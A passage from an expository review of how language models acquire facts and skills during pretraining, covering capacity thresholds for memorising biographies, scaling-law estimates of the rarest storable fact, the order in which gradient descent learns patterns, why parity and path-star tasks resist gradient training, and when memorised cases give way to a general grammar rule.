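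Suppose a fact occurs with frequency f per token of training text. Storing one bit about it, such as which half of the possible birth years contains the right one, saves one bit of surprisal at each occurrence, so the average loss falls by f bits per token. Each further bit lowers the loss by the same amount until the fact is complete. If biographies make up a share r of the training text, called the mixing ratio, and the fact has frequency p within the biographies, then f = r × p.

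Unlike the biographies, web text contains patterns that range from very common to very rare. The first bits of capacity used on it lower the loss a great deal, and each further bit lowers it less. In a small model, the next web pattern may still be worth more than f, in which case it is best to store no biographies, even if all of them would fit easily. In a larger model, the common web patterns are already stored, and the value of the next one falls to f. All the biographies then become worth storing at once, because they have the same frequency.

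Gu and colleagues prove this for an ideal learner that makes the best possible use of limited capacity. Up to a certain size, it does no better on the biographies than guessing. Once it exceeds that size by the number of bits the biographies contain, it has stored all of them. Raising the mixing ratio has the same effect for a model of fixed size. When the training data contains only biographies, nothing competes with them for capacity, so the loss falls steadily as capacity grows, without a jump.

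### Three thousand exposures and almost no recall

To test the prediction, Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies with FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of filtered web pages. On this mixture they trained models built like Pythia, a public family of language models in many sizes. They then gave each model the start of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and counted the answer as correct only if the most likely continuation matched the biography exactly.

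A model with 70 million parameters was trained on 32 billion tokens that included 320,000 biographies. It recalled almost none of them when biographies made up 25% or less of the training data, and recall climbed steadily only above 30%. A model with 410 million parameters, trained on data that included 1.28 million biographies, stayed near zero up to 30% and reached 80% recall at 40%. Models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters showed similar jumps. The loss on the biographies also changed abruptly, so the effect wasn't caused by exact-match scoring.

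Gu and colleagues tested whether the smaller models only needed more time by keeping the 70-million-parameter model training at a ratio of 20% for 512 billion tokens, until it had seen each biography about 3,000 times. Recall was still near zero. Limited capacity can't explain this by itself, because the biographies come to 16 million bits, at roughly 50 bits each, and the model could hold about 140 million at 2 bits per parameter. The 410-million-parameter model also stayed near zero in its longer run, but it saw each biography only about 200 times, so its result is much weaker evidence.

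The theory describes a learner that has finished training, so no finite run can confirm that recall would stay at zero forever. But the training time needed to reach a given accuracy suggests a real barrier. As the ratio r fell towards 40%, this time grew in proportion to 1/r, as one would expect if the model only needed enough exposures. Below 40%, it grew much faster. At 25%, reaching 40% recall took more than twice as long as it would have even under exponential growth.

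An experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li shows that other text can also reduce what a model stores without using up its capacity. They mixed useful biographies with seven times as many junk tokens, drawn from biographies of 100 million other people. Each useful fact still appeared 100 times, but the model stored 20 times less useful information than without the junk. It had learned hardly any of the junk, because most of those people never appeared, so the junk must have slowed learning. Longer training recovered most of the loss: when each useful fact appeared 1,000 times, the model stored only 1.3 times less than the model trained without junk had after 100. Junk that repeated biographies of the same 1,000 people did no harm. Putting a special marker before every useful biography cut the 20-fold loss to a twofold one.

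Skills can show the same threshold as facts. Gu and colleagues took OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, and replaced every document containing the word "slope" with worked examples of calculating the slope of the line through two points. The coordinates were random whole numbers from 0 to 99, which allows about 99 million questions, so a model could hardly rely on memorised answers. When this data was mixed with web text, accuracy on new questions stayed low and then rose abruptly as either model size or the mixing ratio increased. The experiment tested one simple procedure in a uniform format. Real mathematical text contains many skills at different frequencies, and averaging over their thresholds would hide the individual jumps.

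### Two ways to get facts over the threshold

A fact's own frequency determines whether it is worth storing, so Gu and colleagues tried two ways to raise that frequency without giving the biographies a larger share of the text.

One remedy was to discard some of the biographies. With all 1.28 million, the 410-million-parameter model recalled almost nothing even at a mixing ratio of 30%, which already hurt its performance on other tasks. Keeping a random 25% of the biographies raised recall across the full set to 23.5%. The model never saw the other three quarters, so it must have learned nearly everything it was shown. Keeping 56% raised recall to 39.8%, but at 62.5% each biography again appeared too rarely, and recall fell to near zero.

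The other remedy, compact knowledge mixing, adds a short version of each fact. Gu and colleagues applied it to Wikipedia biographies of 275,000 people, adding lines that contained only a name, a birth date and an occupation. A short line takes few tokens, so the same share of the text can state each fact more often. When these lines amounted to 10% of the original biography tokens, the model learned four times as many facts, and at 30% it learned 20 times as many. The overall share of biographical text stayed at 10%.

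### How often a fact must occur

The knapsack account also predicts how rare a fact can be before a model of a given size should leave it out. In the scaling law, the term A/N^a is the loss due to limited size. Adding one parameter lowers it by

a·A / N^(1+a) nats per token.

If each parameter holds c bits, one bit of capacity is worth 1/c of that amount. A bit spent on a fact with frequency f saves f × ln 2 nats per token, since one bit is ln 2 = 0.693 nats. At the threshold frequency f*, the two values are equal, so

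f* = a·A / (c · ln 2 · N^(1+a)).

For example, with the corrected constants from Besiroglu and colleagues (A = 482 and a = 0.348) and c = 2, a·A is about 168 and c · ln 2 is 1.386, so f* is about 121/N^1.348. The last column of the table applies this formula to 15 trillion tokens, the training set of an 8-billion-parameter model that Morris and colleagues cite.

| Parameters | One occurrence per | Occurrences in 15 trillion tokens |
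|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 500 million tokens | 30,000 |
| 1 billion | 11 billion tokens | 1,300 |
| 7 billion | 150 billion tokens | 100 |
| 70 billion | 3.4 trillion tokens | 4 |

These values are rough and describe an ideal learner. The derivation attributes the whole N term to limited room in the weights, although larger networks also learn more from the same data. Its last row is outside the range of the fit, whose largest models had about 16 billion parameters. The ambiguity that Mlodozeniec and Frei showed on artificial data makes such extrapolation risky in practice too. On four published sets of training runs, curves that fitted at least as well as the standard one gave estimates of the computation needed to reach a given loss that differed 14-fold to 146-fold.

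The last row also shows that a model with 70 billion parameters would have room for a fact that occurs four times in its training text. But Allen-Zhu and Li's models needed hundreds of exposures to learn facts efficiently, so a large model is more likely to miss a rare fact because the fact appears too few times in training than because the model lacks room for it.

Gu and colleagues tested the exponent directly. They gave 10,000 biographies very unequal frequencies, mixed them into web text at a ratio of 1%, and found the frequency at which each model's recall dropped below 80%. This threshold was proportional to 1/N^1.152. Their models' loss on web text had an exponent of 0.283, which predicts 1.283, close to the measured 1.152. Differences in the exponent matter over a wide range of model sizes. Going from 1 to 70 billion parameters lowers the threshold 134-fold with an exponent of 1.152,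 but 307-fold with the corrected Chinchilla exponent.

Existing models fit the pattern loosely. On PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions about facts of varying popularity, larger models in the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families could correctly answer questions about less popular subjects. The minimum popularity needed for correct answers roughly followed a power law in model size within each family, with different slopes. Gu and colleagues had to use Wikipedia page views as a stand-in for frequency in the training text. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses the relationship in reverse to estimate models' undisclosed sizes from their answers to questions about obscure facts.

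A smoother account is also possible. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and had an automated system check the titles, authors, years and other details. For 16 models with known sizes, from 1 to 405 billion parameters, the quality of the references followed an S-shaped curve:

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

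P is the number of parameters, S the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The other letters are fitted constants. The curve explained 60% of the variation across all 16 models and 74% to 94% within single families.

Smith and colleagues explain it by superposition, in which a network represents more facts than it has dimensions. The facts' directions overlap, so recalling one brings interference from others. Frequent facts leave a stronger signal and larger models have less interference, so recall quality depends on the signal-to-noise ratio. On this account, a rare fact is stored faintly, whereas on the knapsack account it isn't stored at all. The S-curve is consistent with both accounts, since an average over many facts with sharp but different thresholds would also look smooth. Smith and colleagues also say that other curves could fit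 their data.

### Syntax first, then facts in order of frequency

So far, web text has been one undivided competitor for room. The Syntax-Knowledge model by Pan and colleagues divides it into two parts. In this model, a random process writes each sentence by picking a piece of knowledge and then expressing it through one of a fixed number of syntactic patterns. The number of patterns never grows, but the stock of knowledge does. When the n-th sentence is due, the process returns to an existing topic k with probability

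(N_k − α) / (n − 1 + β)

and opens a new topic with probability (β + αK) / (n − 1 + β). N_k is the number of earlier sentences on topic k, K is the number of topics so far, and α and β are constants. Popular topics attract more sentences and new ones keep appearing, so in the long run the i-th most common topic has a frequency proportional to i^(−1/α).

Pan and colleagues prove that after n sentences, the best possible predictor's average excess loss is at most of the order

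d_knw / n^(1−α) + n_s·d_syn / n,

leaving out logarithmic factors. Here d_knw and d_syn are the numbers of values that describe one topic and one syntactic pattern, and n_s is the number of patterns. A hundred times more text cuts the syntax term a hundredfold. From experiments on FineWeb-Edu, they infer that topic frequencies in real text fall with an exponent between 1.35 and 1.5. At that rate, the same hundredfold increase cuts the knowledge term by a factor of only three to five. Syntax therefore comes first, though this follows largely from the assumption that grammar is finite and knowledge isn't.

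They leave syntax aside and, for a model with C bits of capacity, minimise Σ pᵢDᵢ(mᵢ) subject to Σ mᵢ ≤ C, where pᵢ is the frequency of topic i, mᵢ is the number of bits given to it, and Dᵢ is its remaining loss. They assume that Dᵢ falls exponentially with each further bit. If each bit halves the loss, a topic 1,000 times as common as another gets about ten more bits, since 2¹⁰ is about 1,000. Both topics then contribute the same amount to the average loss. A topic gets no bits if it is so rare that its first bit would reduce the average loss by less than a bit used elsewhere, and all of its loss remains. This is the same rule as in the knapsack account, except that a topic can be partly stored.

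To test this, Pan and colleagues trained models on biographies with power-law frequencies and measured the loss separately for four classes of people, from the most to the least frequent. In small models, only the loss on the most frequent class fell. As the models grew, that loss levelled off and the next class began to improve, in the order that the optimisation predicts. Within a single training run, the loss at first fell for all four classes at once, which they interpret as the model learning syntax, and then fell fastest for the most frequent people. A model with 7.2 million parameters consistently got facts wrong if they occurred fewer than 508 times, however many times training went through the data.

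When all the people were equally common, the loss stayed nearly flat up to a critical size, dropped steeply and levelled off again, rather than following a power law. The smooth scaling curves of real language models may therefore arise because some of the things they learn appear more often than others.

### Abilities as discrete units

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) had proposed this explanation two years earlier, for skills as well as facts, in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They suppose that everything a model learns comes in units, called quanta, that it either has or doesn't have, such as a fact or the ability to continue a numbered list. They also suppose that the model learns these units in order of how often they help with prediction, and that the k-th unit helps on a share of tokens proportional to k^−(α+1).

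After a model has learned n units, the loss it can still remove is the sum of the shares of all the units it hasn't learned, which is proportional to n^−α. If every unit takes the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N, and that loss falls as N^−α. This has the same form as the N term in the scaling law, with α = a. The rarest unit a model can fit then has a frequency proportional to N^−(1+a), the same exponent as in the threshold for facts.

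It is a strong assumption that every skill takes equal room. Under the knapsack account, a model could store a rarer skill that takes little room instead of a common but complicated one, so the order would depend on value per bit and not on frequency alone.

Michaud and colleagues first built a problem that fits their assumptions, with 500 tasks whose frequencies followed a power law. In each task, a small network received 100 random bits and had to compute whether three particular bits contained an odd or even number of ones. The network learned each task abruptly, but the average loss over all tasks fell smoothly, as a power law.

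The results were less clear for language models. In the Pythia family, the loss on most tokens improved at several model sizes, and it dropped all at once on only some tokens. Michaud and colleagues suggest that most predictions draw on several units. They had only one training run per size, so some of the sudden drops could be noise. They also say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete.

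To look for the units, they took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouped those that would change the weights in similar ways. Many groups made sense, including one for continuing sequences of numbers. Group sizes fell with an exponent of 1.24, with an uncertainty they put at 0.2 or more, compared with the 1.08 predicted from the model's scaling. Smith and colleagues found an exponent of 1.23 for the frequencies of scholarly concepts and call the agreement strikingly close. Given the uncertainty, the agreement is weak evidence that the two measurements capture the same thing.

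Limited capacity alone can produce power-law scaling, so a power law doesn't prove that abilities come in discrete units. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (2026) derives such laws for a simple predictor that represents tokens by fixed random vectors, and also finds the predicted effect of width in experiments on natural text.

The quantization model predicts the effect of training time less accurately than the effect of model size. It assumes that the time to learn a unit is inversely proportional to how often the unit is used, which gives an exponent of α/(α+1) for training steps or data, where α is the exponent for size. With the corrected Chinchilla value of 0.348 for size, the predicted exponent for data is 0.258, but the fitted value is 0.366. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) also reports accurate predictions for size and underestimates for training steps. It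 compares the quantization model with a "Domino" model, in which learning one skill sets off the next. The Domino model predicts equal exponents for size and training steps, which is closer to published results. However, if frequencies are exactly inversely proportional to rank, both models predict no gain from a larger network, which disagrees with observations.

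## What gradient descent learns first and what it fails to find

Gradient descent follows the downward slope of the loss from the current weights. It doesn't compare different uses of the weights, so it differs from the learner in the knapsack account, which makes the best possible use of its capacity. The model learns a pattern early if it gives a steep slope at the start of training, but may still not have learned a pattern with a faint slope when training ends. Some patterns give almost no slope until the model has learned nearly all of them, and gradient descent may never find these, even if a few lines of code could express them.

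### Why shared patterns come first

The gradient of one example is used to find the weight changes that would lower the loss on that example fastest. Training follows the average gradient over a batch of examples. Suppose a batch has 1,000 sentences, and each sentence's gradient has a part of length 1 that improves punctuation and a part of length 10 that helps predict a name found only in that sentence. The punctuation parts all point in the same direction, so their average still has length 1, but each name part points in its own direction, so averaging shrinks it to 10/1,000 = 0.01.

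A small step along this average reduces one sentence's loss in proportion to 1 × 1 = 1 through punctuation and 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 through the name. The reduction through punctuation is ten times larger, even though the sentence's own gradient is ten times larger for the name. If the sentence-specific parts of some gradients point in opposite directions, they cancel and even less of them remains in the average.

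*Coherent Gradients* (Chatterjee, 2020) proposed this as the reason neural networks learn general patterns even though they have enough capacity to memorise their training data. *Generalization vs. Memorization in Autoregressive Deep Learning* (2025) recounts later experiments that support the idea. In these, optimisers that suppress directions supported by only a few examples greatly narrowed the gap between training and test performance, even when many training labels were wrong.

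*Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022) objects that the argument holds only at the very beginning of training. Once a network classifies the ordinary examples correctly, a small set of difficult ones strongly influences the gradient. The same happens in a language model, because the gradient from a token shrinks as the model's probability for it approaches 1. The argument therefore applies only to the order of learning. The model learns shared patterns first, then one-off details once the shared patterns no longer produce much gradient.

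A rerun of a real training stage shows both kinds of learning. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated the final 50 billion tokens of pretraining for OLMo 2 1B, an open model with a billion parameters. They matched documents in pairs, inserted one chosen at random from each pair, and compared the result with the original run, which otherwise had the same data. Training on an arXiv paper once raised its log-probability by 0.023 nats per token more than that of its partner, which was left out. Other arXiv papers that were not inserted also gained 0.042 nats per token, from training on related documents. The model thus gained more from what the papers had in common than from the details of any one of them.

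Learning a simple pattern can also prevent a network from learning a complicated one. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) used artificial data in which a simple feature and several complex ones each fully determined the answer. The trained networks still classified perfectly after the complex features were scrambled, but did no better than chance after the simple one was. This is probably because the simple feature alone brought the loss close to zero, leaving almost no gradient for learning the others.

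### Two patterns of different strength

*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) gives an exact formula for the time a simple network takes to learn a pattern. The network has two layers of weights and no nonlinear steps, so its output is the input multiplied by both layers. Each pattern in the data links a set of inputs to a set of outputs. Its strength s measures how strongly those inputs and outputs occur together across the training examples, so a pattern that occurs twice as often is twice as strong.

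Let a be the weight that the first layer gives to a pattern and b the weight in the second layer. The network reproduces the pattern with strength ab, and its squared error is proportional to (s − ab)². Gradient descent changes the weights at the rates

τ da/dt = b(s − ab) and τ db/dt = a(s − ab),

where τ is one divided by the learning rate. The remaining error s − ab pushes on both weights, but the push on each is multiplied by the other weight. Because both start near zero, almost nothing happens at first. Growth then feeds on itself until ab comes close to s.

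If a and b start out equal, their product u = ab follows τ du/dt = 2u(s − u). The time it takes to grow from u₀ to u₁ is

t = (τ/2s) · ln[ u₁(s − u₀) / (u₀(s − u₁)) ].

In this example, two patterns have strengths 3 and 1, and both start at u₀ = 0.001. The table shows how much of each the network has learned, with time in units of τ. At a learning rate of 0.001, one unit is 1,000 passes through the data.

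| Time | Pattern of strength 3 | Pattern of strength 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 98% | 5% |
| 3 | 100% | 29% |
| 4 | 100% | 75% |
| 5 | 100% | 96% |

The strong pattern is half learned at time 1.33 and the weak one at 3.45. Apart from the logarithm, which changes slowly, learning time is inversely proportional to strength. At time 2, the strong pattern is almost complete and the weak one almost absent, although the network has room for both. If the middle of the network is too narrow for all the patterns, the network has learned only the strongest ones when training ends.

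The formula is exact only for linear networks with uncorrelated inputs and starting weights that keep the patterns separate. In simulations by Saxe and colleagues, networks with ordinary random starting weights and networks with nonlinear units also followed the predicted curves fairly well on a task with 32 items. The researchers warn, however, that the agreement for nonlinear networks probably depends on the task.

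The order in which patterns are learned also depends on the optimiser. Some recent language models, including DeepSeek-V4, train with Muon, which rescales each update so that all directions in a weight matrix move by roughly the same amount. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) presents theorems for a simplified Muon in the same linear network, where every pattern grows at the same speed from the start. Both weights increase at a constant rate, so their product grows as the square of time. A pattern is therefore complete after a time proportional to √s, and weaker patterns finish first.

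In experiments with small networks, the full Muon optimiser also learned features more evenly than plain gradient descent. The inverse relation between a feature's strength and the time taken to learn it therefore may not hold for models trained with Muon. Rare patterns still have a disadvantage, because when a batch doesn't contain a pattern, the optimiser has no gradient from that pattern to rescale.

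### From single tokens to long dependencies

In ordinary text, the strongest patterns involve very few tokens. The frequency of "the" helps with prediction at every position, while a dependency between two sentences on the same page helps only occasionally. Researchers describe the short patterns with n-grams, which are sequences of n tokens. A unigram is a single token and a bigram is a pair.

Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, tested when models rely on unigram and bigram statistics. They generated one set of artificial text that matched only the unigram frequencies of real text, and another that matched its bigram frequencies. They then measured the loss of Pythia models, with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, on both sets throughout training. The loss on each set reached a low point between steps 64 and 256, with unigrams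 first. It then rose until about step 1,000, because the models had begun to predict structure that the artificial text lacked. In the larger models it later fell again, probably because they could now infer the artificial text's statistics from the context.

Belrose and colleagues also prove that n-gram frequencies correspond to moments, such as averages and correlations, of the vectors that represent tokens. This connects the result to earlier findings on image networks. The theorem doesn't show that models learn these statistics in order. They support that claim only with a heuristic argument and their experiments.

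The same order appears in at least two other kinds of network, Mamba and RWKV. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compared over 1,400 checkpoints, saved copies of a model from different points in training, across transformers and these two architectures. In all three, the predictions first correlated most strongly with single-word frequencies, then with pairs, and so on up to sequences of five words. When the correlation with single-word frequency peaked, three simple quantities explained 86% to 98% of the variation in the models' log-probabilities: a word's frequency, its five-word probability and its similarity in meaning to the context. That share later fell, most in the largest models, but never below half. The Mamba and RWKV models were small, however, with at most 169 million parameters and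 about two billion tokens of training.

The trend continues for longer dependencies. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) measures how much context a model needs to recover 90% of its full performance on a token. On average, the more context a token needed, the later the model learned it, even beyond 256 tokens of context.

*Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) uses an artificial grammar to show why a model has to move past local statistics. Some of the grammar's rules produce two symbols and others three, and the same three symbols in a row can come from one three-symbol rule or from a leftover symbol followed by a two-symbol rule. Transformers first predicted the last symbol from the two before it, which mixes up these cases, and their loss matched the value calculated for a predictor that can't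 tell them apart. They improved only by learning to distinguish the cases, and then learned the grammar's rules in stages.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked when abilities emerged in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, using 91 simple tasks and models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. Copying came first, followed by text changes such as uppercasing, then word forms such as plurals, then translation and other tasks that need knowledge, and finally multi-step arithmetic and harder reasoning. For each model, they ranked the tasks by when it first reached 80% accuracy. The average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.81 over 45 pairs, even though the models had different training data.

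Some of that agreement may come from tasks that neither model in a pair ever learned, because these all tie for last place. The correlations also dropped substantially when the researchers measured each task against a model's own best score instead of a fixed threshold. The researchers also compared combined tasks, such as uppercasing a translated word, with their components. In 54 of 76 comparisons, the combined task appeared no earlier than either component, and in three it appeared before both.

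### How a fact enters the weights

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) tracked how language models learn individual facts. They took partly trained OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and continued pretraining them, adding passages about invented subjects such as a government on Mars. Each passage appeared once, ten times in identical form, or ten times in different wordings, with 100 training steps between appearances. After every step, they measured the log-probability of the right answer in test sentences.

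Each exposure immediately raised the log-probability, which then fell until the next exposure. The increase was largest for a sentence copied from the passage, smaller for a paraphrase, and smallest for a sentence that combined several statements. The larger model gained more from each exposure. Later checkpoints did not gain more than earlier ones, so longer pretraining doesn't seem to make a model better at absorbing new facts.

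If R is the share of the gain that remains after t steps, forgetting roughly followed

R(t₂) − R(t₁) ≈ −a · log(t₂/t₁).

The model therefore loses as much between steps 100 and 1,000 as between steps 1,000 and 10,000. At the middle checkpoint of the 7-billion-parameter model, a for copied sentences was 0.25 after identical repetitions and 0.21 after paraphrases. Forgetting was generally slower after paraphrases, though not on every test at the latest checkpoint.

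Chang and colleagues extended this line to the point where nothing remains. They suggest that a model can never accumulate a fact whose appearances are further apart than that. This would be a second obstacle for rare facts, besides the threshold frequency set by capacity, but the suggestion depends on extrapolation.

The later rerun of OLMo 2 1B suggests that traces of a document can last a long time. After 23,852 updates, the model kept up to 21% of its highest measured gain on documents that Banaei and colleagues had inserted in the first 4,000. The true share was probably lower, because the first measurement came on average about 500 updates after insertion, when some forgetting had already happened. The learning rate also fell to zero over this training stage, which limited further forgetting. When the researchers repeated arXiv papers up to 32 times, the gain grew almost exactly in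 proportion to the number of exposures.

Recall doesn't grow as steadily, because the right answer has to become more probable than its competitors. If it starts with a probability of 1/1,000 and a rival has 1/10, it must gain about 4.6 nats to overtake the rival. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) finds that in models with 360 million parameters, accuracy on invented facts rose quickly over the first 300 exposures and levelled off at around 1,000.

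A fact can also drop out of a model's answers and come back. *LensLapse* (2026) follows a small model through 38 checkpoints on a sentence that should continue with "Tokyo". "Tokyo" first became the top prediction at step 8,000, but it lost that place for most of steps 12,000 to 56,000 and was on top at only ten of the 38 checkpoints. Meanwhile, the probability of "the" rose and fell, which suggests competition between a common word and the fact.

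A fact can remain in the weights after it stops being the model's top answer. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), researchers trained a model on one fact after another by repeating plain statements. Facts that the model could no longer give in answer to any question still kept about 69% of the log-probability they had gained. This report calls such facts weakly stored.

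### The plateau before recall appears

Chang and colleagues added facts to models already trained on at least 170 billion tokens. A model that starts from random weights also has to learn how to look facts up. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied this by training a 44-million-parameter transformer on fictional biographies with six facts per person. They tested the model on sentences whose wording had not been used for that person in training.

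The model first learned which cities, employers and other answers were common overall. Its loss then plateaued at the level an ideal predictor would reach using these frequencies but no information about individuals. The model began to connect people with their own facts only after this plateau. The plateau's length was nearly proportional to the number of people.

During the plateau, the model was developing the attention patterns it needed for recall. Attention determines which earlier tokens affect a transformer's prediction. To predict where someone was born, the model has to carry information from the name to the position where it predicts the answer. Without that connection, the error signal from a wrong city spreads over irrelevant words and hardly reaches the weights that could link the name to the right city.

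Zucchet and colleagues tested this explanation by training one model, saving its attention patterns at various stages, and forcing a new model to use them from the start. Patterns saved after the plateau eliminated the new model's plateau. Patterns from very early in training were worse than those of an untrained network, probably because they directed attention away from the name and toward words such as "born", which predict typical answers.

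This resembles the linear network, where the gradient on each weight depends on the other weight. Stored facts about a person and the mechanism for looking them up are each of little use until the model has the other. Zucchet and colleagues also offer a statistical explanation, in which the model has to see several biographies of the same person before it can tell that the answers belong to that person.

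When some people appeared much more often than others, the plateau was shorter, but the model learned about the rest more slowly. The best schedule trained on a small group first and then on everyone. The three phases also appeared with other model sizes and with a recurrent network in place of attention. Whether they occur in ordinary pretraining is conjecture, since hundreds of different lookups develop there at once. *LMEnt* (2025) finds that in pretraining on real text, a fact's frequency alone doesn't determine when a model learns or forgets it.

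### Parity and the missing slope

Gradient descent can fail to learn a function even when the model has plenty of capacity and data. Parity is one such function. Each example consists of n random bits and a label showing whether a fixed, hidden subset of those bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Unlike encrypted text, parity can be learned efficiently. Each example gives one linear equation about the hidden subset, and Gaussian elimination can solve for the subset after little more than n examples.

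To see why gradient descent has trouble, write the answer for a subset S as h_S(x), which is +1 for an even number of ones and −1 for an odd number. Let f(x) be the network's output and g(x) the rate at which it changes with some weight. For a loss of half the squared error, the gradient for that weight is

E[f·g] − E[h_S·g].

The term E[f·g] is the same whatever the hidden subset is, so all information about the subset is in E[h_S·g]. There are 2ⁿ possible subsets, and the answers for any two of them agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they are uncorrelated. For functions like these, the squares of the correlations with g add up to a fixed total:

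Σ_S (E[h_S·g])² = E[g²].

The average squared signal is therefore E[g²]/2ⁿ. With 30 bits, the typical signal is about 1/33,000 the size of g. Random variation in a batch of M examples is roughly 1/√M the size of g, so it takes about a billion examples to determine the direction of a single step. With 100 bits, it would take about 10³⁰ examples.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah proved a bound of this kind in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017). The argument holds for any network because it assumes nothing about f. Finding only some of the relevant bits doesn't help, because the parity of even 29 of the 30 has no correlation with the parity of all 30.

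The problem is much easier when the subset is known to be small. There are only 161,700 ways to choose three bits out of 100, which leaves a signal that a long training run can detect. This is consistent with the earlier result that Michaud and colleagues' small network learned many three-bit parities. The theorem also assumes uniformly random bits. If ones are more common than zeros, parities of smaller subsets correlate with the answer, which gives gradient descent some slope to follow. Ordinary text is far from uniformly random, so parity is an extreme case of a difficulty that is usually milder in language.

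### Functions that depend on every token

When the subset is always the entire string, there is only one function to learn, so the counting argument does not apply. Transformers still do poorly on this function, especially on strings longer than those in training. Hahn and Rofin (2024) explain this in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* through sensitivity, the average number of input bits that would change the answer if flipped one at a time. For 100 random bits, parity has a sensitivity of 100, because every flip changes the answer. A majority vote has a sensitivity of only about 8, because a single flip can change the answer only when the vote is nearly tied.

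Attention combines information from many positions by averaging, so one bit among 100 usually has a small effect on the result. To compute parity, a transformer has to greatly amplify these small effects, which also amplifies tiny errors in its weights. Hahn and Rofin prove that for long inputs, transformers whose outputs are highly sensitive to the input occupy isolated points among the possible weight settings, so a slight change in the weights destroys the function they compute.

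The theorem describes where the solutions lie but not the path that training takes. In experiments, small transformers that learned parity did end up in sharper and sharper valleys of the loss as the strings grew longer. The explanation should also apply to larger transformers because it is based on the architecture, but it only covers a single prediction made without intermediate text.

### When the next token gives the plan away

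Next-token training can itself leave gradient descent without a slope to follow toward a solution. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) demonstrated this in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* with a path-star graph, which has several arms of equal length leading from a start node. The model receives the connections in random order, along with the start node and a goal at the end of one arm, and has to write the path between them. A short program can do this by following the connections back from the goal and reversing the result.

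During pretraining, a model predicts each token from the correct preceding text, a practice called teacher forcing. Once that text includes the first node of the correct arm, the model can predict each later node by looking up which node follows the current one, without using the goal. Only the first node requires looking ahead, and with five arms, a model that has learned only the easy lookup chooses the correct arm one time in five.

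Predicting the later nodes might have trained the model to trace the arm back from the goal, but the easy lookup brings their loss close to zero and removes that training signal. The model then has to learn the entire search from the loss on the first node alone. Tracing the arm halfway back from the goal doesn't reveal which first node is correct, so partial progress barely reduces that loss, much as with parity. More data doesn't help, because the easy lookup works on every new example.

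Bachmann and Nagarajan found the failure in both transformers and Mamba models. They also tried training models to predict the path without seeing the correct earlier nodes. This worked only in some cases, but *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) considers it evidence that teacher forcing causes the problem.

These experiments cover only one artificial task, and no theorem extends their results to planning in general. Plans are rarely so completely hidden in ordinary text. A writer who intends a particular conclusion usually leaves hints before the first decisive word, and gradient descent can learn from each hint.

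### Writing out the intermediate steps

Gradient descent has a slope to follow on parity when the training text includes intermediate results. For the bits 1, 0, 1, 1, the text could give the running answers odd, odd, even, odd. Each answer depends only on the previous one and one new bit, so its sensitivity is two however long the string is. Hahn and Rofin found that small transformers trained on such steps no longer ended up in sharp minima.

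The same method helps with a hidden subset. If the text gives the combined parity of the first two relevant bits, a learner looking at 30 bits has to choose among 435 pairs instead of about a billion subsets. After that, each step adds one bit to a result already in the text. *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) proves that a recurrent network can learn parity efficiently by gradient descent when its training data includes the intermediate results. The problem remains infeasible without them.

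A path-star problem also becomes a series of easy predictions if the text lists the path backwards from the goal before giving the answer. Each node on an arm has only one connection leading back towards the start, so each step is a single lookup, and the first node of the answer is already in the text when the model has to predict it. This helps only if the training text includes these steps, rather than just the final answers, or the model has some other way to learn them.

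## When memorised cases turn into a general rule

A model can often lower its loss on a training example either by storing the example or by learning a rule that covers it. Each stored example takes up additional capacity, while a rule takes up a fixed amount however many examples it covers. Once the examples are numerous and varied enough, the rule therefore needs less capacity than storing them.

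### What a list costs and what a rule costs

In *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026) trained small transformers on an artificial language simple enough that both costs can be calculated. The language has 60 words in six categories of ten, called A to E and U. Every sentence has one word from each category, in the order A, B, C, D, E, with the U word at either the start or the end.

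A model that has learned nothing about the language gives every word a probability of 1/60 at each of the six positions, so a sentence takes 6 × log₂ 60 = 35.44 bits. A model that has learned the grammar only has to encode which of ten words fills each position and whether the U word comes first or last. That takes 6 × log₂ 10 + 1 = 20.93 bits, so the grammar saves 14.51 bits per sentence.

To use the grammar, a model has to store the category of each word. There are 60!/(10!)⁶ ways to sort 60 words into six categories of ten, so this takes about 141 bits, and the word order takes a few more. After about ten different sentences, the grammar saves more bits than it takes to store. A learner would need more than ten sentences to discover the grammar, because about a third of the words would not have appeared by then.

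The variety of sentences in a text matters as much as their number. If a text just repeats the same ten sentences, encoding it with a list takes far fewer bits than encoding it with the grammar. The list takes 354 bits to store, and indicating which sentence comes next then takes log₂ 10 = 3.3 bits each time, compared with 20.93 bits under the grammar.

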